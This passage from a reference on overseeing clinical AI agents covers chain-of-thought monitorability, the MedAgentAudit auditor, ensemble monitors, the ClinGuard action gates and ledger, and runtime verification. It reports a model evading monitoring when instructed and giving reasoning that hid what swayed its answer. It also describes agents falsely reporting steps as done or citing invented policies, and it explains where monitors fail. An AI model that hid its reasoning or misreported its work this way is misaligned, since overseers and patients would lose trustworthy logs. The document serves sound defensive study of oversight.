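Hiding the reasoning from the grader does not remove all of the pressure on it to look good. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training that makes answers look good may do the same to the reasoning. People who rate answers may also be influenced by reasoning they have seen. However, rewarding sound reasoning steps might make models safer, and Korbak and colleagues would accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in how models behave.

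The same risk would arise if a vendor trained a clinical agent to write reasoning that doctors rate highly. The logs would become more pleasant to read, but a monitor might learn less from them. A rationale that an agent writes for the clinician also deserves less trust than its working notes, because training has already pushed the model to make its answers look good.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

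OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor at most lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short, sometimes empty, and left out evidence that the monitor needed. The results are already corrected for noise, so noise is unlikely to explain the drop. Monitors that could read Astra's reasoning still did substantially better than those given only its actions.

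The two test environments with health queries are the closest these studies come to a clinical test, since the rest are mostly mathematics, science questions, coding and office tasks. OpenAI says that the health queries are not meant to test diagnosis. Astra's disadvantage largely went away with longer reasoning in "Missing Evidence", but not in "Patient Opinion". In the latter, the change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. This is worrying for a hospital, because such a log could appear to show careful medical reasoning when the patient's own view had swayed the decision. However, Astra's final answers in this environment cited the change more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only the answers did better than before.

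Astra sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to, apparently on tasks that need little written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. The company says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is well behaved.

A hospital that switches to a newer model could therefore lose much of its reasoning log without changing its own software. The hospital could track how long the logs are and how many are empty, and set the agent to reason for longer where the delay is acceptable.

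A change in architecture could do more lasting damage. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times. Each extra pass lets a model do more steps before writing anything, which weakens the necessity argument. The safety experts Fortune quotes feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

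### What a clinician can judge from the text

Where the reasoning is available, a clinician still needs to know what to look for in it. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, set out a scoring scheme from September 2026. By "expressed" reasoning they mean the use of information, the justification and the decisions that a reader can see in a model's response. The rubric has seven domains, with scores from 1 to 5:

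- factual accuracy, and support for claims about the patient
- the quality of the reasoning steps, including whether any critical step is missing
- diagnosis and the choice of tests
- the order and trend of events over time
- the handling of uncertainty, including requests for missing information
- safety
- communication with the intended reader

A separate flag marks safety-critical errors, and good scores elsewhere cannot cancel it.

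Under the rubric, the anticoagulation agent's claim in the warfarin case that no other drug interacts would score fairly well on support. Jiang and colleagues judge claims about the patient by the evidence available to the model, and the list the agent had read contained no antibiotic. The agent could score poorly on requests for missing information. If the scoring key for the case lists rechecking the medication list as essential, an agent that never did so can score at most 2 there, unless it did something else that counts under the key. Writing "I should recheck the list" would not count as a request when the agent was able to make one, so a reader needs to see the tool calls as well as the reasoning.

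Clinicians have to review the criteria for each case before anyone scores it, and a ward has no reviewed criteria for a newly admitted patient. The rubric is therefore better suited to testing agents before a hospital uses them, or to reviewing cases afterwards, than to stopping an order. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether two raters would give the same scores, or whether the scores are clinically useful. They also warn that a high score is not evidence that the written reasoning produced the answer. To find that out, researchers would have to change the evidence or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

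## The case for a separate auditor of the agents' discussion

The argument for an auditor agent is that conflicts like the one in the warfarin case arise between agents, so a monitor should read the messages they exchange.

An agent that has given an answer may defend it, or drop it to fit in with the others. An auditor takes no part in the discussion, so it has no earlier answer to defend. It also depends less on the agents' stated reasoning, because it can still read their messages when that reasoning is short or hidden.

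### How MedAgentAudit works

*MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this idea. A later, heavily revised version of the study audits six multi-agent systems with quite different designs. ColaCare gives its agents clinical roles, has another agent merge their views, and asks them to review the result. MedAgents works in a similar way but recruits specialists to suit each case. In MAC, general medical agents debate until a supervisor decides that they agree. ReConcile has no supervisor. Its agents read each other's answers, revise their own and vote, with more weight given to confident votes. HealthcareAgent sends one preliminary analysis to safety reviewers, who look for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors. MDAgents sorts questions by difficulty, giving the simple ones to a single agent and the hardest to several teams.

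Each system answered 100 questions from each of six datasets with each of four models, for a total of 14,400 cases across all systems. Three datasets are text (US licensing exam questions, questions about research abstracts, and a much harder expert exam), and three contain pathology or radiology images. All the questions were multiple choice, and none came from live care. All agents in a run used the same model.

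To decide what the auditor should look for, Gu and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the faults in 720 discussion logs. Two clinical experts merged its labels into ten failure modes. When experts then read 360 further logs, they found no failure that fell outside the ten:

- Understanding the case: an agent misreads the facts, or ignores the image or the question.
- Discussing it: an agent has the wrong specialty for the task, gives only generic knowledge, repeats earlier views, or leaves a conflict unresolved.
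- Deciding: the deciding agent overrules a correct minority, trusts a claim because of who made it, ignores contradictions in the supporting reasons, or reverses its own view without new evidence.

At fixed steps, the software sends the auditor the question, any image, the agents' discussion so far and a prompt about one failure mode. The auditor, which runs on Gemini-3-Flash, returns a 1 or a 0 with an explanation. The agents never see this verdict, so the audit does not change the diagnosis. The results therefore fairly represent how the agents behave when nobody intervenes, but the revised study did not test whether an auditor's warnings lead to better answers.

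Discussion did not reliably improve accuracy. With Gemini-3-Flash, a single model answered 66 of the 100 hard exam questions correctly, and the six systems answered between 69 and 73. With GPT-5.2 on the research abstracts, the single model answered 77 correctly, and all six systems did worse, answering between 67 and 72. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, because each test had only 100 questions.

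### The test for an unresolved conflict

The prompt for unresolved conflicts has two conditions. The discussion must contain "mutually exclusive claims regarding a specific clinical finding", and the agent under review must reach a conclusion that "fails to explicitly acknowledge or refute" the opposing view. Suppose one agent reports an opacity in the left lung and another reports clear lungs. A third agent that simply concludes "pneumonia" fails the test. It passes if it mentions the disagreement and tries to resolve it.

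The warfarin discharge would probably pass the audit. The infection agent's claim that the bacteria are sensitive to trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and the anticoagulation agent's claim that the INR is stable are both true. The anticoagulation agent's statement that no other drug interacts comes closest to a contradiction, because the new antibiotic order makes it false. But no agent mentions that the antibiotic interacts with warfarin, so the auditor would have to supply that fact itself. Its prompt doesn't include instructions to do that or to check whether two plans are safe together.

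The test works better in the variant where the record-reading agent leaves warfarin off the list of current drugs. The list then implies that the patient takes no warfarin, while the anticoagulation plan specifies a dose of it. An auditor can notice this contradiction without knowing pharmacology. The discharge agent fails the test if it merges the plans without comment.

Even then, the auditor has to run the conflict probe at the right time. Gu and colleagues run it only when agents analyse or review a case. They use other probes, including the one for neglected contradictions, when an agent merges views or decides. In the warfarin discharge, the two plans are first brought together at the merge, so a hospital would want to run the conflict probe there too.

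One logged case shows how narrow each probe is. A team of agents had to say whether the trachea on a chest X-ray was in its normal position. They all answered yes, but during the review the lung specialist objected that it deviated to the right. The merging agent wrote in both rounds that everyone had found it central. The auditor was checking only whether the merging agent had contradicted itself, so it correctly returned a 0. The team's answer was also right, but the summary omitted the specialist's objection, and that probe could not have detected the omission.

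The ten prompts deal fairly directly with two of the five kinds of conflict that can arise between clinical agents: contradictory facts and disagreement lost in a summary. They don't cover unsafe combinations, incompatible goals or outdated information. A hospital could write a prompt to check whether any two proposed actions would harm the patient together, though a fixed rule is more direct for well-known drug pairs. The hospital would need to validate the new prompt from scratch, since an auditor that is good at spotting contradictions may be poor at spotting harmful interactions.

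### False consensus

The auditor most often flagged agents for repeating their initial views, which it found in 98.42% of cases. It also flagged authority bias (trusting a claim because of who made it) in 28.76%, unresolved conflicts in 9.33%, neglected contradictions in 5.48% and suppressed correct minority views in 5.11%.

Each figure is the share of audited cases in which the auditor flagged at least one step. Agents have many chances to repeat something in a long discussion, so the 98.42% can include cases in which most contributions were useful. The auditor checked fewer than 14,400 cases. The denominator for misread facts, for example, is 12,451, mainly because MDAgents sent most questions to a single agent, which left no discussion to audit. ReConcile decides by vote, so it has no deciding agent whose reasoning the auditor could check.

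A probe that goes off in 98% of cases is useless as an alarm, but the finding implies that agreement among the agents can be misleading. The prompt defines repetition as a contribution with no new evidence, criticism or check, such as "I agree with Dr. X, it is pneumonia". When three agents agree in this way, the system has only one opinion, repeated twice. This is false consensus, meaning agreement that does not come from independent checks of the evidence. It can do harm in a hospital because a clinician who reads that three agents agree will naturally take it as stronger support than one agent's view.

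Agents that share a model are especially prone to repeating one another. If a fact is missing from the model, it is missing from every agent in the team, whatever specialty each agent's prompt assigns. Repetition is not always a fault, because when the first agent is right and the case is simple, the others may have nothing to add.

An unchecked claim can also gain support through authority bias. The auditor flags this when the deciding agent accepts a finding because of the speaker's title, or because the answer is long and full of jargon. In the warfarin trace, the discharge agent read no patient data and accepted both plans as complete. An auditor might flag that step without knowing that the drugs interact. A pharmacist who saw the flag would at least know that nobody had checked the plans against each other, though not what was wrong with them.

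Neglected contradictions are the most deceptive kind of false consensus, because the agents reach the same conclusion for reasons that cannot both be true. In the prompt's example, two agents diagnose pneumonia, one from the left lung and one from the right, and the deciding agent reports that they agree.

The low figure for suppressed minorities, 5.11%, does not show how often a lone agent that is right gets overruled. It is a share of audited cases, most of which may never have had a correct minority to suppress, because agents that share a model may seldom disagree. This probe is also harder for the auditor, which has to work out which side was right. The prompt lists the question, the image and the discussion as inputs, but no answer key. On the hard exam, Gemini-3-Flash alone got about a third of the questions wrong.

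### Telling the agents about their conflicts

In the October 2025 version of the study, the auditor did intervene. After the agents gave their first opinions, an auditor running on a DeepSeek model listed the contradictions between them. The software added these contradictions to the agents' later prompts, and the auditor tracked whether any agent addressed each one.

The agents left 66.1% of the conflict points unaddressed after the first round, 37.4% after the second and 31.0% after the third, so a warning in the prompt was often not enough. The systems also differed widely, with ReConcile leaving 82.37% unaddressed overall and MedAgents 24.47%.

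These percentages are not directly comparable with the much lower 9.33% in the revised version. The October figures are shares of the conflicts that the auditor found, while 9.33% is a share of all cases, including those with no conflict. If 10 of 100 cases contained one conflict each and the agents ignored 3 of those conflicts, the October method would give 30% and the revised method 3%. The two versions also used different models and auditors, so the figures would not be comparable even if they were converted to the same denominator.

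Gu and colleagues interpret the fall as evidence that more discussion resolves more conflicts, and they may be right. However, the experiment did not include a comparison group of agents that worked without the conflict points. Several of the systems also stop as soon as the agents agree, so the third round had a different mix of cases from the first. And an agent can address a conflict without settling it correctly. A hospital that adopted this design would still need a rule for the conflicts that remain, such as holding the order until a clinician has reviewed it.

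### How accurate the auditor is

All these rates come from the auditor's own judgments, so Gu and colleagues had six clinical experts check a sample. For each of the ten failure modes, the sample included 20 steps that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it had not, 400 in all. Three experts judged each step without seeing the auditor's verdict, and the majority decided.

| | Experts found a failure | Experts found none | Total |
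|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor flagged the step | 152 | 48 | 200 |
| Auditor did not flag it | 6 | 194 | 200 |

The top row gives the auditor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Of the 200 flags sampled, 152 (76%) were correct. This estimate is sound because the sample was drawn from the auditor's flags, although the sample weights the ten failure modes equally, unlike the real stream of flags.

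The study also reports that the auditor catches 96.5% of real failures (a sensitivity of 0.965), averaged over the ten failure modes. The pooled table gives almost the same figure (152 of 158). But this figure depends on the sample's even mix of flagged and unflagged steps. For most failure modes, the auditor flags far fewer than half of the cases. If 3% of the unflagged cases still hide a failure, as in the sample (6 of 200), the auditor would miss a larger share of failures.

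The following correction is this reference's own arithmetic and does not appear in the study. Take 1,000 cases and the flag rate for neglected contradictions, 5.48%:

- The auditor flags 54.8 cases. At 76% precision, 41.6 of them are real failures.
- It leaves 945.2 cases unflagged. If 3% of these hide a failure, it misses 28.4.
- There are therefore 70.0 real failures, and the auditor catches 41.6 of them, or 59%.

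For any flag rate f, the implied sensitivity is 0.76f / (0.76f + 0.03(1 − f)), where 0.76 is the share of flagged cases that are real failures and 0.03 is the share of unflagged cases that are failures. At the 28.76% flag rate for authority bias, the auditor catches 218.6 real failures per 1,000 cases and misses 21.4, a sensitivity of 91%. At lower flag rates, it misses a larger share of the real failures.

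The pooled figures don't account for some of the ten failure modes being easier to detect than others. The next table repeats the calculation with each mode's own validation results.

| Failure mode | Cases flagged | Flagged items confirmed | Unflagged items with a failure | Implied sensitivity, pooled figures | Implied sensitivity, mode's own figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated initial views | 98.42% | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 | over 99% | over 99% |
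| Authority bias | 28.76% | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 91% | 100% |
| Unresolved conflicts | 9.33% | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 72% | 100% |
| Neglected contradictions | 5.48% | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 59% | 50% |
| Suppressed correct minorities | 5.11% | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 58% | 100% |

Each entry in the last column depends on only 20 unflagged items, so the encouraging results are uncertain. If 14% of unflagged items contained a missed failure, a sample of 20 would still have about a 5% chance of showing none. If that were the true rate for unresolved conflicts, the auditor would be catching only about a third of them. The data are compatible with detection rates from about a third to nearly 100%. For a firmer answer, a hospital would need experts to read several hundred unflagged discussions, which is tedious because most contain no failures.

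The estimates also combine expert judgments of single steps with flag rates for whole cases. If each unflagged step independently had a 3% chance of containing a failure, about 11% of cases with four such steps would contain at least one. The true sensitivity for cases could therefore be lower than estimated, but it could also be higher, since an auditor that misses a conflict at one step may catch it at the next. The 59% and 91% are best read as illustrations of how misleading 0.965 can be.

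The three expert judges often disagreed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.62 on unresolved conflicts and only 0.41 on neglected contradictions. Some of the auditor's apparent errors may therefore be cases on which reasonable clinicians differ.

The auditor, Gemini-3-Flash, is also less independent than its separate position suggests, because it was one of the models under audit. It reported misread facts in 8.35% of image cases from systems that ran on Gemini-3-Flash, 15.14% of those from GPT-5.2 systems and 33.82% of those from GLM-4.6V systems. The Gemini systems answered slightly more image questions correctly than the GPT-5.2 systems (about 83% against 80%), so their low rate may be accurate. But if the auditor misreads a scan in the same way as the agents, it will report that they read it correctly. The study can't separate these explanations, though running a second auditor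 from another developer on the same logs would have helped.

### Agents that settle drug conflicts themselves

A hospital could instead ask the agents to find and settle conflicts themselves. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues tested such a system in July 2025 on patients with several chronic conditions.

A general practitioner (GP) agent reads the case, sets clinical goals and lists conflicts between drugs or between a drug and a condition. It then recruits specialist agents for the conflicts outside its competence. If a conflict needs several specialists, they state their views and criticise each other's for up to five rounds. The limit is five because the agents mostly repeated themselves after that. If they still disagree, a mediator agent summarises the arguments and proposes a settlement. The GP agent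 combines the settlements into a revised prescription.

The study compared this team with a single GP agent that followed the same steps without specialists, and with a plain model that only proposed a plan. It used four models and four written benchmark cases. In one case, which closely resembles the warfarin example, a 67-year-old woman on long-term warfarin receives trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a urinary tract infection. The reference solution is to change the antibiotic, or to cut the warfarin dose by 10 to 20% and test the INR from day 3 to 5.

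With all four models, the plain version kept both drugs and did not specify how to change the warfarin dose. The single agent and the team both switched to nitrofurantoin, another antibiotic, which removed the interaction. Since the single agent did as well as the team, the benefit seems to have come from the instruction to look for conflicts before prescribing, not from the discussion.

The other cases were more mixed. For a man who needed lung surgery two months after receiving a heart stent, the team using the Mistral model found 5.5 of the 6 recommended actions, while the single agent found 3. For a man with kidney disease and an irregular heartbeat, the team's plan had one fewer drug interaction than the single agent's when they used two of the models, but one more when they used GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues report that dialogue brought in more relevant information but sometimes also inaccurate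 details. They conclude that a single agent performs as well as a team, although they still see some promise in teams.

Four cases are too few to settle the question, and all four models are now old. The single agent also saw the whole case, an advantage that the agents in the discharge example lack. If anything, the warfarin result supports using an auditor, because a reader who sees both drugs and is told directly to look for conflicts can find this one without a debate.

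An earlier version of the same system is a closer match for the way hospitals divide work. There, every specialist agent wrote its own drug plan at the start, and the system merged the plans before it looked for conflicts. The merged plans contained redundant drugs and more risk of conflict, so the team dropped that design. (The paper describes this outcome but gives no figures for it.)

The mediator is a poor substitute for an auditor because it acts only on conflicts that the GP agent has already listed. If the GP agent misses a conflict, the specialists don't discuss it and the mediator doesn't resolve it.

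### When agreement does carry information

Agreement between AI systems can be good evidence when the systems are built separately. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used this idea to monitor software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The FDA had cleared the product, but the hospital could not inspect its inner workings.

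Their Ensembled Monitoring Model consists of five image-recognition networks with different architectures, each trained separately to detect bleeding. All five analyze the same scan as the product, without access to one another's answers, and the monitor counts how many agree with the product. If the product reports a bleed and all five agree, the radiologist can be more confident than usual. If two or fewer agree, the radiologist should be less confident and read the scan in the conventional way. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief by members of the same team, recommends the method partly because it needs no access to the vendor's model.

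Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 stored scans, of which 45% showed a bleed.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 91% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 65% |

All five networks agreed with the product in 64% of the cases where it was right (1,479 of 2,327) and in 23% of those where it was wrong (138 of 592). Unanimous support was thus about 2.7 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one, which made it useful evidence that the product was right. If five agents just repeat whatever the first one wrote, they support right and wrong answers equally often, and a clinician learns nothing from their agreement.

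The 138 unanimous errors also show that separate training did not make the networks fully independent. Suppose each network were wrong on one scan in five, about as often as the product, and erred independently of the other networks and the product. The chance that all five would share a given mistake by the product would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so it would probably not happen once among the product's 592 errors. It happened 138 times because some scans are hard for every network. Most of these scans showed a very faint bleed or something that closely resembled one, such as a calcification. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

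Shared training data may also have contributed. The vendor does not disclose its product's training data, which may have included the same public scans used to train the five networks. The team could prevent this overlap for a second, open-source detector by training it on one half of the public data and the monitor on the other.

A hospital can't apply this method directly to a team of agents, because the agents answer different questions. The five networks all answer one yes-or-no question, so any difference between their answers is a disagreement. The infection agent's plan can conflict with the anticoagulation agent's even when the two agents don't disagree. The method would better suit several auditors who read the same exchange and each judge whether it contains a conflict. For their agreement to be good evidence, the auditors should run on models from different developers and give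 their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. Their errors would probably still overlap, perhaps more than those of the five networks, because language models learn from much of the same public text. None of these studies has tested this approach.

Separate models can still miss an error if they all depend on the same faulty input. Stanford HAI notes that measuring uncertainty covers only one dimension of oversight, since flawed data or a poor image can also spoil a result. An incomplete text summary can do the same. If the record-reading agent leaves warfarin off its summary and no other agent mentions the drug, auditors from different developers could all find the discussion consistent.

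## The case for checking proposed actions against rules and the patient record

Even when the record-reading agent's summary omits warfarin, the hospital's medication list still contains the drug. A program that compared each proposed order with that list would find the warfarin without reading the agents' discussion.

People who favour gates regard an agent's text as poor evidence of what it did, let alone why. An agent can write "referral sent" when it hasn't sent one. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, warn that a model trained to hit a measurable target can learn to write as if it had completed a step when it has done nothing. It may also cite a hospital policy that doesn't exist. (This team is at Duke University and is not the one that tested teams of prescribing agents.) A gate checks the proposed action against the patient's record and a set of rules, so a persuasive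 explanation doesn't affect the result.

### How ClinGuard checks an action

ClinGuard is a supervisory program that sits between an agent and the hospital's systems. The agent cannot act directly and can only submit a structured proposal. In the paper's worked example, a patient is ready to leave hospital for a skilled nursing facility, and an agent proposes to send the facility a referral packet.

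Before the agent proposes an action, ClinGuard takes a snapshot of the data behind the decision, such as the patient's active prescriptions and latest kidney test. It also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short fingerprint that will no longer match if anyone later changes the data. ClinGuard then checks the proposal only against the data the system had at that moment.

The proposal goes through five gates in order:

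1. Permission: the agent must be allowed to take this action and to see the data it used.
2. Evidence: every claim in the proposal must point to a source.
3. Policy: the proposal must meet the requirements of the hospital and the insurer, and break none of their prohibitions.
4. Completeness: the proposal must contain everything needed to carry it out and must not contradict itself.
5. Accountability: ClinGuard assigns a level of risk, and the action must have a named human owner and any signature that the level requires.

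ClinGuard stops at the first gate that the proposal fails. It returns one of four verdicts. "Approve" lets the action proceed, "revise" sends it back to the agent with instructions, "veto" blocks it, and "escalate" passes it to a person. A veto normally comes with an escalation. In the worked example, the packet lacks a screening form required before a nursing-facility referral, so the proposal fails the policy gate. ClinGuard sends the proposal back to the agent with instructions to attach the form and try again.

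The gates apply fixed rules, so the same proposal, snapshot and rule versions always produce the same verdict. Some rules depend on vague clinical concepts, such as whether a patient's circulation is unstable. ClinGuard judges these from measurements where it can, such as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes. If the measurements are missing, a separate classifier may suggest an answer from the notes. If the classifier's confidence is below a threshold, initially 0.9, ClinGuard treats the answer as unknown, and an unknown answer never leads to approval.

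A high-risk clinical order stays a draft until an authorised clinician signs it, even if it passes every check. Only low-risk administrative actions could proceed without a person's approval, and ClinGuard would automatically require approval for them again if near misses or delays increased.

### A ledger that reveals tampering

ClinGuard records every verdict in a ledger. Each entry contains hashes of the snapshot, the proposal, the verdict, the action and the previous entry. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and an investigator who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

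Wu and colleagues call this tamper evidence rather than immutability because an administrator with enough access could still delete the latest entries, leaving a shorter but unbroken chain, or replace both the ledger and the software that verifies it. They therefore require the hospital to send the newest hash regularly to an outside witness, use write-once storage, and give oversight staff a read-only copy.

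Even an intact ledger shows only that nobody changed the record afterwards. The medication list could have been wrong when ClinGuard copied it, and the ledger contains nothing about orders that bypassed ClinGuard.

### What the Duke team has tested

Wu and colleagues built a working prototype but have not used it in live care. They do not claim that it improves safety, outcomes or workload. The records came from MIMIC-IV, a research archive of old hospital data, and from a generator of synthetic patients.

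| Part of ClinGuard | Status |
|---|---|
| Gates, verdicts and ledger | Built and run on retrospective records |
| Rules for placing patients in nursing facilities | Built and run on retrospective records |
| Confidence thresholds for reading notes | Built with default values, not yet calibrated on hospital data |
| Automatic withdrawal of autonomy | Built, never triggered in live use |
| Sending approved actions to a commercial record system | Specified only |
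| Five other workflows, including discharge home | Specified only |
| Effects on patients and staff | Not evaluated |

The team tested the gates by taking real proposals from an agent and damaging them in five ways. They removed a required item, cited an invented policy, skipped a checkpoint, used an outdated snapshot, or reported a half-finished job as complete. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 damaged proposals for synthetic patients and 87.4% of 500 based on MIMIC-IV. It caught at least 99% of each type of fault except missing items. Its score for missing items was low because the screening form was absent from every record, so the check had usually fired before the team damaged the proposal.

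These figures show that the checks work as designed on faults the team derived from the checks. Naturally occurring errors may be harder to catch, and none of the five faults was a conflict between two orders.

In a separate load test, ClinGuard approved none of 674 proposals. The reasons included missing forms and insurance records, so the refusals may have been correct, but the test does not show that ClinGuard can tell a good proposal from a bad one. The gates and the ledger added little delay, typically about a tenth of a second in total. The whole process took about 25 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model.

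A randomised trial at Duke is planned, with time to placement and the amount of repeated work as its main outcomes. Three of the paper's authors are inventors on a pending patent for the methods.

### Two safe actions that are unsafe together

A simple gate might well catch the original warfarin conflict. The patient is already taking warfarin when the infection agent orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, so a rule about that pair of drugs could stop the order. The conflict becomes much harder to catch if the constructed case is changed slightly, so that the patient already has an INR test booked for day 5 and the hospital's rule allows the two drugs together if there is a test within seven days.

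The infection agent orders the antibiotic, which is acceptable because of the early test. Meanwhile, the anticoagulation agent finds a stable INR and no antibiotic, so it moves the test to day 28. This is also acceptable, because a patient who takes warfarin alone can wait four weeks.

| | Antibiotic | Next INR test | Safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Day 5 | Met |
| After the antibiotic order alone | Yes | Day 5 | Met |
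| After the test is moved, alone | No | Day 28 | Met |
| After both actions | Yes | Day 28 | Broken |

A short definition, which does not come from any of the systems described here, makes this exact. Let s be the patient's current state, including drugs and booked tests, and let S be the set of states that satisfy the safety rules. Write a(s) for the state after action a. Two actions a and b are in joint conflict if

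a(s) ∈ S and b(s) ∈ S, but b(a(s)) ∉ S.

Each action keeps the patient within the rules, but both together do not. (In this example, the result is the same whichever action comes first.)

A gate that checks each action against the starting state s calculates a(s) and b(s), finds both acceptable and approves both actions. It never calculates b(a(s)), the state after action a and then action b. Better pharmacological rules would not help, because the gate already has the right rule and applies it correctly.

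The gate can avoid this by checking each action against the state that earlier actions will produce. After approving the antibiotic, the gate adds it to a working copy of the patient's state. When the request to move the test arrives, the gate finds both drugs and a test on day 28, and blocks the move. The working copy must include pending orders, which the gate has approved but nobody has signed or carried out. If it includes only active prescriptions, the antibiotic won't appear there until a clinician signs the order, and the gate will allow the late test.

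The gate must also finish with one action before it starts on the next. Otherwise, two copies of the gate could both read the starting state at 09:05 and each approve an action without accounting for the other's. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves a more general version of this point for software agents. A gate prevents every unsafe sequence of effects if all effects pass through it, it handles them one at a time, it rejects every step that would be unsafe after those already completed, and its rejections stop the actions. The guarantee no longer holds if any of these conditions fails. To extend the argument to pending orders, a hospital would have to treat them as if they had already been carried out.

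Checking actions in sequence covers conflicts among three or more actions without searching every combination. But the gate blocks whichever action arrives last, which may not be the one a clinician would change. If the request to move the test had come first, the gate would have stopped the antibiotic, even though keeping the early test is the simpler solution. Some actions are also safe only as a pair. Switching a patient from one blood thinner to another means stopping one and starting the other, and a gate that checked these separately could reject both, so the agent would have to submit the switch as one action.

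ClinGuard does not solve this problem as it stands. The paper describes one coordinating agent, and none of the five gates compares proposals from different agents. The worked example also requests only prescriptions with the status "active". In FHIR, the health-data standard that ClinGuard uses, an unsigned draft has a different status, so ClinGuard's policy of keeping high-risk orders as drafts could hide the antibiotic from the next check. ClinGuard rejects proposals that rely on an outdated snapshot, which would help if every pending order produced a new snapshot. A hospital could probably widen the query and take a new snapshot after each approval, but nobody has tested that version.

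### Rules about the order of events

Some rules depend on what happened earlier as well as on the patient's current state. Runtime verification, a technique from software engineering, turns such a rule into a small program that reads events as they occur and gives a verdict after each one. The program stores just enough information to apply the rule, so it doesn't have to reread the whole history.

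Take the rule that no agent may book the next INR test more than seven days ahead if trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole has been ordered and not cancelled since. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, this is

late_test → ¬(¬cancel S order),

where "x S y" means that y happened at some point and x has been true ever since. The monitor needs to remember only whether there is an antibiotic order in force. The following events are invented.

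| Event | Order in force afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticoagulation agent books a test for day 5 | No | Allow |
| 2. Infection agent orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | Yes | Allow |
| 3. Anticoagulation agent asks to move the test to day 28 | Yes | Block |
| 4. Infection agent cancels the order before the first dose and chooses nitrofurantoin | No | Allow |
| 5. Anticoagulation agent asks again to move the test to day 28 | No | Allow |

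Events 3 and 5 are identical requests with different verdicts, which a filter that looks at each request separately could not produce. However, the rule would miss the conflict if the anticoagulation agent moved the test before the infection agent ordered the antibiotic. The monitor would allow both actions, so the hospital would need a matching rule for the antibiotic order. Checking the patient's state is simpler for this conflict. Temporal rules are more useful when the requirement is about the order of events, for example when a pharmacist must approve a dose after the latest kidney result.

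The monitor also has to distinguish attempted actions from those that took effect. The blocked request at event 3 belongs in the audit log, but it never changed the patient's care. Ferrando points out that a monitor built to treat any forbidden attempt as a permanent violation may go on to block harmless requests. A clinical monitor should usually log the attempt and check the next request against the actions that took effect.

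Ferrando tested two monitors on a simulated agent that repairs computer systems. One checked the order of events, such as whether a recent approval came before a repair. The other checked the content and destination of reports. Each monitor alone let through two of six unsafe requests, while together they blocked all six and none of the 28 safe ones. When Ferrando removed the label that tied each approval to a particular incident, the monitor accepted an approval for one incident as permission to report on another. In a hospital, the same mistake would let an order for one patient go through on a pharmacist's approval for another.

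*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026), a larger study, applied the technique to privacy law, using four rules based on the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR. One rule forbids an agent from processing data for a purpose such as marketing unless the person has already consented. The monitor accepts consent only from the application's own consent record, so a user's message saying "I already consented yesterday" does not count. Likewise, a clinical gate should not accept the sentence "pharmacy has approved this" as proof of approval.

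Kahani and colleagues ran 400 hostile conversations with each of four simulated agents, one of them medical. The agents had instructions to do whatever the user asked, and without a monitor they often broke the rules. With the monitor, no violations got through as long as it correctly identified the kinds of data in each message. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the monitor blocks every violation it detects. The tests in which the team made the monitor miss some of the data are more informative. When it missed 10% of data categories at random, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the rule and the agent. When it missed 50%, up to 60% got through.

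One rule, about the purpose of an action, was unaffected at every level of noise because the monitor took the purpose from a separate field that the team had left intact. A hospital should expect a similar pattern. Rules that use the drug code and dose in an order can be very reliable, but rules that depend on a sentence in a clinic note will be only as reliable as the software that reads the note.

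### What blocking cannot do

Even a perfect gate has limits, because it can only stop or change an action. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate can enforce when it cannot undo an action. Any violation of the rule must happen at a definite step, and the gate must be able to recognise that step in advance from the history and facts available to it. "Never exceed the daily limit of paracetamol" qualifies, because a particular order would take the total over the limit.

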